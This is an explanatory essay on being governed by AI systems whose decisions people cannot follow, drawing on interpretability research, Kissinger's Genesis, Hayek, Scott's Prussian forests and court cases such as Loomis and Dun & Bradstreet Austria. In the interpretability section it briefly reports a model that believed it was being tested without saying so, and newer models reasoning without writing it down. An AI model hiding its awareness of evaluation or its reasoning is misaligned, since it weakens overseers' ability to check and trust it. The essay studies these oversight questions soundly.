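# Being governed by AI that people cannot follow

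## What being governed beyond one's understanding means

Public offices and companies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets what. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that people have no real way to appeal when an AI system refuses them a loan, a welfare benefit or parole and nobody can explain why. Today's systems have narrow tasks. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution across most kinds of thinking, might use a model of a whole society with more detail and more interacting parts than any person could take in. Could such a system govern people, how much control would they keep over it, and what would life under it be like?

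Research on AI safety mostly concerns alignment, which is whether a system's aims are good, and corrigibility, which is whether people could correct the system or shut it down. A system could do well on both and still be impossible to follow. For example, an AI system running a housing office might aim for every family to do well and switch off as soon as a minister asks. The minister would still have to know when to ask. A family turned away would still want to know whether the system had made a mistake, which good aims do not rule out.

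The discussion from here on assumes that the system means well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes much the same assumption, because questions about the institutions around a system would be moot if it pursued ends of its own. The assumption is generous, since people who cannot follow a system will also find it harder to tell whether it means well. But it separates the problem of being governed by a system people cannot follow from the problem of a system with bad intentions.

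### What a decider has in view

A representation is the internal picture of the world that a person, an office or an AI system uses to make decisions. A housing officer's picture of a family is limited by how much a person can hold in mind at once. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory (the store that holds information while a person works on it), puts that limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. One item can combine several facts, so an experienced officer may treat "behind on the rent since the divorce" as a single item.

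The limit on how many things people can relate to one another at once is harder to get around. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues gave people bar graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others, so people cannot solve the problem in pieces. Accuracy and speed fell sharply between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), and one comment at the four-way level was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford worried that people past the limit may fall back on a simpler version of the task, leave something out and decide wrongly.

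A government file can hold more entries than anyone could remember, and it outlasts the clerk who opened it. But it reduces a household to the boxes on a form, so the office can't see anything the form omits. The philosopher Eric Schliesser points out another difficulty in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026): bureaucracies make a population legible to the state but make the state's own workings harder to see, so governments then need specialists and auditors to keep track of the bureaucracy.

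In a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, the representation is a long list of numbers. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sets out the usual model of what the numbers encode. The network tracks many features, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Each feature has a direction in the space of possible lists, and the representation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

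h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the list of numbers, each w is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's value for the current input. A single number in h need not mean anything by itself, because many features contribute to it. There can also be more features than numbers in the list, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. This is tolerable as long as few features are active at the same time.

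*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that a larger network can hold more distinctions because its longer list of numbers leaves more room between directions. Each doubling of the list's length should roughly halve the interference between features, and four families of openly available language models fit that prediction. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, thinks that superposition is mostly a misreading of the evidence and that individual neurons have readable jobs. But Cammarata also finds that larger networks draw finer distinctions. In versions of an image model spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, a small network would have one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. The dispute matters much more for how readable networks are than for how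 many distinctions they can draw.

In housing, a small system might have one feature for "single parent", while a large system might have hundreds of features for situations that no form lists. A separate question is whether such features also become stranger to people as a system becomes more capable. Some of the best evidence on this comes from grandmasters who studied the chess ideas of the program AlphaZero.

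### Secrecy, opacity and incomprehensibility

Take one invented decision. A city refuses a family's application for a flat, and the family wants to know why.

Suppose first that the city uses a ten-factor scoring formula bought from a company that keeps the weights as a trade secret. Anyone who saw the full formula could redo the calculation by hand. People cannot follow the decision because of secrecy, which a court or legislature could end by ordering disclosure.

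Now suppose that the city uses a neural network and publishes all of it. The family downloads several billion numbers and still can't tell why it was refused. The refusal may have depended on something simple, such as a missed payment and a record that wrongly gives the family a second home, but nobody has the means to find that in the numbers. This is opacity, where people lack the tools to read the system. Better tools would help, but a court order would not, because the city has already published everything.

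Finally, suppose that the tools exist and work perfectly. Every feature has a plain label, and the family can look up what each one contributed. They find thousands of considerations, each changing the weight of the others, and no small group of them settles the decision. The family can understand any page of this record, but neither they, their lawyer, nor the engineers who built the system can follow the decision, because it exceeds what a human mind can hold even with everything disclosed and readable. This is incomprehensibility, which Rost also distinguishes from opacity. Neither a court order nor a better tool removes it. The city can make the system decide in a simpler way, or people can find some ground for accepting its decisions other than being able to follow them.

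All of these look the same to the family, who receive a letter of refusal with no reasons they can use. These problems can also occur together. A company that claims trade secrecy may also be unable to understand its own system, and no one would find that out until the system was disclosed.

Under Schliesser's definition, a process is opaque when whoever is responsible for it cannot survey, in time, the steps from input to output. Schliesser accepts that a minister who relies on expert advisers already faces this opacity every day. Marwala also grants that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but adds that people can question a flawed human judgment, appeal it and sometimes overturn it, while these remedies cannot keep up with a system that makes millions of decisions a day.

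Recent evidence is mixed on how far tools can reduce opacity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to turn another's internal numbers into a written description, and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The descriptions revealed cases in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) presents short descriptions of single neurons in an open model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) remarks that outsiders cannot tell whether these techniques would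 work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

Meanwhile, two of the main research teams have set less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, which removes one of the easier ways to follow them. Opacity might therefore shrink or grow, but incomprehensibility would remain even if interpretability research succeeded completely.

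### Ten facts and ten thousand

In a second invented example, a housing official weighs 10 facts about a household. Facts can interact, because a low income means something different for a student than for a pensioner. Any n facts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the official has 45 pairs that might matter and could go through them with the applicant in a short conversation.

Suppose a city's model weighs 10,000 facts about an applicant's household. Those facts form 49,995,000 pairs, and an applicant who read one pair a second without rest would need about 579 days to finish. If the facts also interact in threes, there are about 167 billion combinations, which would take more than 5,000 years to read. The applicant would be unable to follow the decision even if the city disclosed every line of the calculation.

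Getting help would not solve the applicant's problem. A thousand volunteers could read all the pairs in about fourteen hours, but each would know only a thousandth of the case, and the decision depends on how the parts add up. Someone would have to combine the thousand reports, and that person would face the same limits as Halford's academics.

A better objection is that most of the pairs may not matter. If a handful of facts determines nearly all of the result, a short summary would tell the applicant everything worth knowing, and the figure of 579 days exaggerates the problem. There is evidence for this. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen for children born in large American cities, using over 15,000 features per family from birth to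 age nine. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically had little advantage over a very simple one. In an earlier contest on the same data, the best entries only modestly beat a formula with four variables.

The result is a limited guide to much stronger systems. The procedure chose at most 50 features for each model beforehand, and there were 2,121 families to learn from. Nobody could find subtle interactions among thousands of facts that way, even if they existed.

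*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) used records on about 6 million Dutch residents and a detailed survey to predict who would have a child within three years. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the real births and penalises false alarms, the best survey-based model scored 0.76, three times the score of a simple formula using age, family situation and education. A formula that used one survey question, whether and when people intended to have children, scored 0.64, while the best model built on the official registers scored 0.59. Some of the remaining error was due to chance. Based on a simulation of the biology of conception and pregnancy, the paper estimates that the highest score any survey-based model could reach is about 0.86 to 0.94.

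Tigges and colleagues found something similar inside networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But which activations are weakest varies with the input, so there might be a short account of one decision even if there is no short account of the system. The remainder can also still be large. If the same share of the applicant's pairs dropped out, nearly 4 million would be left, or 45 days of reading.

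The objection is probably right about many government decisions, but it also weakens the case for having a superintelligence make them. If a short summary explains a decision, an official with that summary could have decided about as well, and the system's main advantages are speed and cost. If the system's decision is much better than any a summary could support, the summary has left out whatever made the decision better. Decisions are therefore most likely to be incomprehensible where the case for letting the system make them is strongest.

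Summaries are still of some use even there. A family can act on "You would have got the flat with one fewer missed payment." But somebody has to check that the sentence is true of the decision, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method provides a partial check on its written descriptions, because the second model cannot rebuild the numbers from a description that loses too much. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful.

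### Adviser, administrator, ruler

How much this matters depends on the system's role. If it is an adviser, it makes recommendations and an official decides. If it is an administrator, it decides cases itself, under rules that people wrote and can rewrite. If it is a ruler, it also sets the rules, including how many flats to build, who gets priority and what counts as need.

If an AI only advises, an official can ignore it when nobody can follow its reasoning, but then loses the good advice along with the bad. If it works as an administrator applying rules, people may be unable to follow a single case but still be able to read the rules and count the results. If it governs as a ruler, it also sets the standard by which people would judge those results.

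Advising can easily become administering, and administering can become ruling. Rost observes that the line between advising and deciding holds in today's courts because judges can still exercise independent judgment. A housing official who gets two hundred recommendations a day and cannot tell good ones from bad will sign them all, so a system that is officially an adviser is in practice administering. Similarly, an administrator told only to "house those in greatest need" has to decide what counts as need, which is a large part of ruling.

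Arrangements can be compared by asking four questions. Who decides? What can people not follow, and is the cause secrecy, opacity or incomprehensibility? What can they still check? What happens if the decider is wrong?

A housing system working as an administrator decides who gets housing by weighing 10,000 facts in a way that is incomprehensible to applicants. They can still check the facts themselves, so a family can point out that it never owned a second home. They can also judge the system's track record without access to its reasoning, by looking at how the families it housed and those it refused are doing some years later. If the system has a fact wrong, one family suffers and the mistake is easy to correct. Weighing the facts wrongly affects every similar family in the city at once, and the results may not show the error for years.

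## Kissinger's warning and the markets and states people already live under

People who judge a housing system only by its results are trusting an authority that gives them no reasons. In *Genesis* (2024), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft research head Craig Mundie fear that AI might bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, 2024).

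The argument starts from the Enlightenment, when European thinkers of the 17th and 18th centuries asked inherited authorities for their reasons. Sinead Bovell (2026) sets out the book's version of it in *How The Enlightenment Ends*, an essay that takes its title from an older work of Kissinger's. For about five centuries, scientists have tested their hypotheses and published their methods so that others could repeat the work, and anyone could in principle follow the reasoning. An AI system can now produce a result that proves correct although nobody can say how the system reached it. People come to rely on such results because they work, and then stop asking for the reasoning. They might come to accept what a model tells them without question, as people once accepted what they believed came from God.

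Kissinger (2018) had made most of this argument six years earlier in *How the Enlightenment Ends*. He credited the printing press with letting empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and worried that AI might achieve the goals people set for it without being able to explain why its actions were best. He warned that people who respond by "merely accepting the results" could lose the ability to think such things through. In an essay quoted in *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023), Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding".

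The 2018 essay does not separate two problems that need different remedies. Kissinger imagines asking a driverless car to justify a terrible choice and being told "You would not understand", because its makers trained it to act and not to explain. This problem is opacity, and better training or tools might fix it. Elsewhere Kissinger asks whether AI's decisions will go entirely beyond human language and reason. That problem would be incomprehensibility, and the warning is much more serious if this is what Kissinger means.

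The claim that people will stop asking has little support. Publishers Weekly complained that the book offers little evidence and a lot of speculation, and the passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* is only a question about whether networks of fast, opaque AIs would lead people into "a cycle of passivity". Bovell's own example suggests the opposite. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and outside mathematicians reviewed the proof and confirmed it. They could do this because the model had produced a proof they could read, whereas someone refused housing is given no proof to check.

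The book is also hopeful. The lawyer Ralph Losey (2025), in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, quotes the authors' belief that AI could provide "a new base-line of human wealth and well-being", after which people might go on working for pleasure and pride. They also imagine cheap substitutes for oil and gas, and longer lives through gene editing. In world affairs, they expect several superintelligences to balance one another, and they hope people will accept a machine as an impartial mediator, much as divorcing couples accept a human one.

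That last hope is hard to reconcile with the warning. A couple can ask a mediator to explain a proposal and can turn it down. Kissinger and his co-authors insist that humans keep "the power of conscious choice", but a public that consciously chose an arbiter whose reasoning it could not follow would still be accepting unexplained authority.

### The price of tin

One reply to Kissinger is that the Enlightenment never produced a world that people could follow. People have long depended on, and often benefited from, arrangements that nobody understands as a whole. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

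Suppose a source of tin disappears and the price goes up. A cannery that has heard nothing about the loss moves some of its products into glass jars because tin is more expensive. Glass then becomes slightly more expensive, and a firm that makes glass lampshades tries plastic. (The cannery and the lampshades are added here. Hayek mentions only tin, its substitutes and the substitutes of those substitutes.) Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why and nobody has given an order. Hayek points out that the price would have had the same effect if the cause had been a new use for tin instead of a lost supply, so the users don't need to know which one happened.

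The price also solves a problem that would defeat a planner. Suppose the cannery would part with a kilo of tin for anything above 2 kilos of aluminium, while a solder maker would give up to 5 kilos of aluminium to get it. A swap at 3 kilos leaves both better off, which means that the tin was in the wrong place. Such gains run out only when everyone who uses both metals would trade them at the same rate:

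rate for the cannery = rate for the solder maker = price of tin ÷ price of aluminium

To make the rates equal by command, a planner would have to know every user's rate and keep up as the rates changed. In a market, each user compares only their own rate with the price and buys or sells until the two match, so the rates become equal without anyone calculating them.

Hayek called this a "marvel" and said that people guided by prices usually don't know why they do what they do. He thought that language and much of inherited culture worked in the same way. Such a pattern is usually called an emergent or spontaneous order, which means that it arises from what many people do without anyone having designed it. Ordinary shoppers act on prices without knowing the reasons behind them, so if acting on results without reasons is premodern, their behavior is premodern too.

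Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, applies the idea to AI in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers and keeps whatever improves its predictions, so developers do not design what goes on inside it. Ball also borrows Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to know what some systems will do is to work through every step. Ball concludes that the demand for complete explanations is left over from the 20th century and that people would be better off dropping it.

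Someone picks the task that a network is trained for, and a city that lets a network allocate flats has decided to do so, whereas nobody decided on the price of tin. Ball may still be right about how networks come to be the way they are.

Hayek's essay is awkward support for a superintelligent government, because he wrote it to argue against central planning. He held that the knowledge that matters in an economy is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no single mind ever has all of it. The tin example therefore shows that people can live well inside an order that nobody fully understands, whereas an AI ruler would be a single decider acting on a picture of the whole.

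### The foresters' tables

Governments have long tried to act on such a picture, and have had to simplify drastically to get one. The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century. Peasants used them for grazing, firewood, food, medicines, thatch and much else, but the treasury was interested in roughly one number, the annual revenue the timber would yield.

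To estimate a forest's saleable wood, the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. An official could use the resulting tables to assess an entire forest from a desk.

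The foresters then began to replant the forest to fit their poor description of it. They cleared the underbrush, cut down the mixed old woods and planted Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows. The peasants immediately lost their grazing and medicines, which the tables did not record. The new forests did very well by the tables' measures, and foresters in much of the world copied them.

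Spruce can take eighty years to mature, and the trouble became obvious only after the second planting. The first crop had apparently been living off soil that the old forest had built up. Clearing away dead wood and undergrowth had removed much of what replenished that soil, and pests that specialised in spruce multiplied. According to a forestry source that Scott quotes, production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The foresters kept planting spruce and responded to these problems with what they called "forest hygiene". They put up boxes for the owls that had nested in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after ant colonies.

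Scott offers the forests only as a parable, and he says in passages reprinted in the Schumacher Center's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* that the book is not a blanket case against planning. In his view, the great disasters required an ambition to reorder society, a state with the power to do it and a public too weak to resist. But the foresters had an excellent record for most of a century before the damage showed, which should worry anyone who plans to judge an AI ruler by its track record.

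### Coarse-graining

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining" for simplifications like the one the foresters made. The term comes from the study of complex systems and means a description of something complicated that keeps some features and discards the rest. Prices, census categories and the foresters' tables are all examples. So are AI models, which compress enormous bodies of text or records into statistical patterns.

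An official's picture of a household can leave out a great deal. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a household, which allows for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, kinds of household. A form that covers only 10 of those facts sorts them into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups. Each group contains more than a million kinds of household, and an official who has only the form must treat them all alike.

A richer picture would clearly help with this. If the foresters' tables had covered soil, insects and the peasants' uses of the forest, the foresters might have left the old woods standing. Farrell and Shalizi, who are sceptical about superintelligence, still accept that language models could bring together knowledge that large organisations have but can't find, such as papers in a field office that make sense only when read alongside figures from another state.

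Still, any system has to treat some households as alike. With 10,000 facts about each one, hardly any two in a country would match, and a system that treated them all as unique could learn nothing from earlier households about the next. The network now does the grouping that the form used to do, and Farrell and Shalizi note that some of its groups may not correspond to any human concept.

They add that statistical models trade worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. A human official who meets an odd case may rethink the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with great confidence. This criticism is fair for many current systems but has less force against a superintelligence, which might recognise an odd case and ask about it.

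Bad reports are a harder problem. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A cleverer reader might have noticed the figures were impossible, but if officials know what an AI system reads, they can try to tailor their reports to it.

Some questions also can't be settled by facts alone, so whoever decides, human or AI, has to choose whose interests come first. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht on this point: "you can't optimize a trade-off". Suppose a city has one flat left, and both a frail pensioner and a family with a newborn need it. A model could predict how each would fare without the flat, but those predictions would not determine how much the pensioner's suffering should count against the child's.

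### A picture that people can argue with

An advantage of crude pictures is that people can sometimes see what is wrong with them, though not easily. Farrell and Shalizi retell the historian William Cronon's account of the grain trade in 19th-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 5% dirt (the numbers here are invented). A grain store owner could buy one load with 2% dirt and a cheaper one with 8%, mix them in equal parts and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt that the store owners were robbing them, but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical and neutral.

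The trick involved only one threshold and two loads of grain, so somebody could eventually explain it. If the grade had depended on a thousand interacting measurements, the farmers might have been just as badly off without ever being able to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to have a similar effect, with citizens knowing that something is happening to them but "flounder[ing]" when they try to describe it.

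The same goes for housing. Suppose a family has taken in a grandmother who sleeps on the sofa, and the city's housing form has no box for her. The family can complain, a newspaper can report the missing box, and a councillor can promise to add it. Suppose instead that a far better system considers the grandmother, along with 10,000 other things, and still refuses the family. The decision may well be fairer than the old one, but neither the family nor the councillor can now point to what is missing.

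People also lose places to hide. Villagers near the German forests kept grazing animals and taking firewood because the foresters could not watch everywhere, and Scott thinks such ordinary resistance is a large part of why rigid schemes never fully succeed. A ruler with detailed enough information could stop it. A kind ruler might allow it, but people would then have these small freedoms only by its permission, which is close to what political theorists call domination.

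### Where the comparison breaks down

All this makes it harder to treat an AI ruler as one more thing that people live with and don't understand. A market has no aims and gives no orders. When tin becomes more expensive, a cannery's managers can pay more, switch to glass or stop making the product, and they know why they chose as they did. Everyone in Hayek's example understands their own part, though nobody understands the whole process. The price of tin has a cause, but it isn't a decision that someone made for a reason. The family that receives a refusal has been given a decision by an authority that could have decided otherwise, so it makes sense for them to ask for the reason.

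Defenders of the comparison could answer that AI has no aims either. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are mainly a way for people to use information others have accumulated, and that seeing them as agents is a mistake. Even if that is right, a system that ranks applicants for housing still works towards some target, and the city still enforces the ranking. The family's question would then be one for whoever chose the target to answer.

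A family that cannot afford any flat on the private market might think this distinction matters little, since they still have no flat and nobody to ask. The Chicago grades also show that people with interests of their own write the rules of markets. But when a market treats people badly, they can turn to a government, which can regulate it or spend money to soften the results. If nobody can follow what the government itself does, it is much less clear where they would turn.

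No citizen or minister understands all of a modern state. It still differs from an AI that people cannot follow, because for most parts of the state there is somebody who does understand, and who may have a motive to speak up. Farrell and Shalizi observe that if the US Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy can recognise the waste because it also has planes, and it has every incentive to tell its friends in Congress. Laws can be long and badly written, but a citizen can read them or pay a lawyer to, and officials often have a legal duty to give reasons. Other foresters could eventually work out even the foresters' mistake, because the tables were simple enough for them to see what was missing.

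*Genesis* would presumably support having AI systems do this checking, and one system might well catch another's mistakes. But the Navy's tip is useful because Congress can understand it. If two superintelligences disagreed about housing policy for reasons no person could follow, people would have to choose between them based on their records. A good record can mislead, since the spruce forests had one for eighty years before they began to fail.

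The reply to Kissinger is right that people managed before AI without understanding everything. That history is much weaker evidence that they could safely be ruled by something that no person can check any part of.

### Those who interpret the machine

People who obeyed an oracle were in practice obeying whoever reported its words. Kissinger compares AI with premodern authority but hardly discusses this danger. Santiago Ramos, the executive editor of the online magazine *Wisdom of Crowds*, expects future leaders to consult AI at important moments as ancient kings consulted a priestess. He thinks that experts who already steer policy would begin to draw their authority from the machine as well as from their training. Voters would then find it hard to tell a good official from a bad one. *Machine Certainty*, an essay published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), asks how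 people could evaluate their representatives' decisions if they expect an algorithm to work out the answers.

An early form of this is already visible. A language model can explain how a government's general goals apply to a case its leaders never considered. According to Farrell and Shalizi, a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. Farrell and Shalizi warn that such a model may give quite different answers to the same question worded differently, and that officials with their own agendas could exploit this. For example, an official who wanted a project approved could try ten wordings and show the minister only the most favorable answer.

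When a system is incomprehensible, its interpreters can also keep secrets, because nobody can check their accounts against the reasoning itself. A lying interpreter looks much like an honest one. A city could require officials to publish every question they ask the system and every answer it gives, which would at least expose the official who tries ten wordings. It could also let residents question the system themselves. That would catch some crude lies, but if a resident and an official got different answers, the official could always say the resident had asked the wrong question.

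## Courts and unexplained scores

A resident who distrusts an official's account of a system could go to court. Judges in the United States and Europe have already heard from people who lost something because of a score that nobody would explain. The systems in these cases were far simpler than a superintelligence, and the main obstacle was that companies kept their methods secret. The rulings still show what judges think a person is owed, and a few of the remedies might work even against a system nobody could follow.

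### Checking the answers

Eric Loomis brought one of the early American cases, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe made to estimate how likely offenders are to commit more crimes. COMPAS rates three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

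The report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to take them into account anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court upheld the sentence, noting that the report listed 21 questions and answers about him, including that he had been arrested twelve times, so he could have corrected a wrong answer.

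This would have let Loomis catch a mistake about his past but not a mistake in the formula. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender, and the court approved that use, saying it improved accuracy, without establishing who was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and gotten few answers, and they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

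The court required reports with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

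The score in this case was unexplained because the formula was secret. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. A formula that people could follow would apparently have worked about as well.

### Checking the calculation

Teachers in Houston got further in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). From 2011 the school district rated many teachers partly on how much their students' test results had improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated a growth score for each teacher, and the rating depended on an index:

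index = growth score ÷ standard error

The index is a teacher's growth score divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. In an invented example, a teacher has a growth score of −3. If the standard error is 1.6, the index is about −1.9 and the teacher is in the second-lowest category. If it is 1.4, the index is about −2.1 and the teacher is in the lowest. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but teachers could lose their jobs over it. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2013–14 it removed a quarter of them.

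SAS kept its software secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher would get. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. Correcting one would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

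The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court found this unfair. The judge thought teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores, and let their claim of unfair procedure go ahead, but did not order SAS to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a public body bases such serious decisions on a secret algorithm and this makes fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

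The two sides settled in October 2017, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district promised not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers had no way to test or challenge them independently.

For this claim, a score was accurate if SAS had applied its own formula correctly, with the right data and working software. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it because the US Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods as long as they are rational. Secrecy again prevented the teachers from checking accuracy, and disclosure could have fixed that, since an expert with the code and all the data could have rerun the calculation. Someone could also rerun a system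 that nobody understands and get the same answer, but would still not know whether the answer was a good one.

### Getting a reason

European law entitles people to more than a chance to check the calculation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more.

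CK sued again, and the Viennese court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complex. It cannot just hand over a formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data about her. If the firm says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see.

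The cause here was secrecy too, but the ruling also applies to systems that people cannot understand, because a firm that published its entire system would still owe CK an explanation. If the system were incomprehensible, the firm could not describe the system's reasoning both briefly and truthfully. It could only tell her what would have changed the result.

Such what-if explanations can be true and still mislead. If a system weighs thousands of facts about CK, many different changes might turn the refusal into an approval. The firm could truthfully say that she would have got the contract if she had held her job for another year, but leave out that she would also have got it if she lived in a richer part of town. Whoever picks the example strongly influences what she complains about.

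Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, for people seriously affected by a decision made with the help of a "high-risk" AI system. If they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. The right applies even if a person takes the final decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this right from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

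An incomprehensible decision may not have any main elements, and an honest answer under Article 86 would have to admit it.

### Remedies that need no understanding

Showing an incomprehensible system to a court in private would not help, because the judge would understand it no better than the applicant. Only remedies that do not require anyone to follow the system's reasoning would still work.

People could still check the facts a system used, as Loomis could, and rerun the calculation, as the Houston teachers wanted to. This would catch wrong data, faulty software and tampering. The drug-test case suggests also getting a second test from somebody else. For example, a city could have a separately built system check every refusal and send any disagreements to an official. But two systems trained on similar records might make the same mistake.

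The Wisconsin rule that a judge must have independent reasons would also still work, but with a serious drawback. If those reasons have to be sufficient by themselves, the judge can use the score only to confirm what they would have decided anyway. The judge would have to ignore anything important that a superintelligence had noticed but the judge could not grasp. The Houston settlement is even stricter. Applied to housing, it would stop a city from refusing a family because of any score that the family could not independently test or challenge.

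*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests what authorities could do when nobody can explain an individual decision. They could publish stable principles for what a system will and will not do, send short letters with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a reliable way to have it reviewed. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) recognises that published principles make a system clearer as a whole but often leave the reasoning behind a particular decision inscrutable. A family might read that the system gives illness priority over time spent on the waiting list, yet be unable to tell whether it did so in their case. A letter could tell them, but only if whoever wrote it knew how the system had reached its decision.

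### Why people are owed explanations

The surest remedy may mean giving up better decisions, so it matters why people need explanations. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need them to look after their interests within institutions that have power over them. They need to know the rules so that they can plan, and the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it.

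The Houston teachers complained that they could not check their scores and that the system was too vague to show them how to earn better ones. The court let the first complaint proceed and rejected the second, so the teachers won more protection for contesting their scores than for planning how to improve them. An incomprehensible system might instead help people plan but leave them less able to contest decisions. It could give a family exact steps to qualify for a flat, which they could follow without knowing why the steps mattered. But if they thought a refusal was wrong, they would have no reasoning to challenge.

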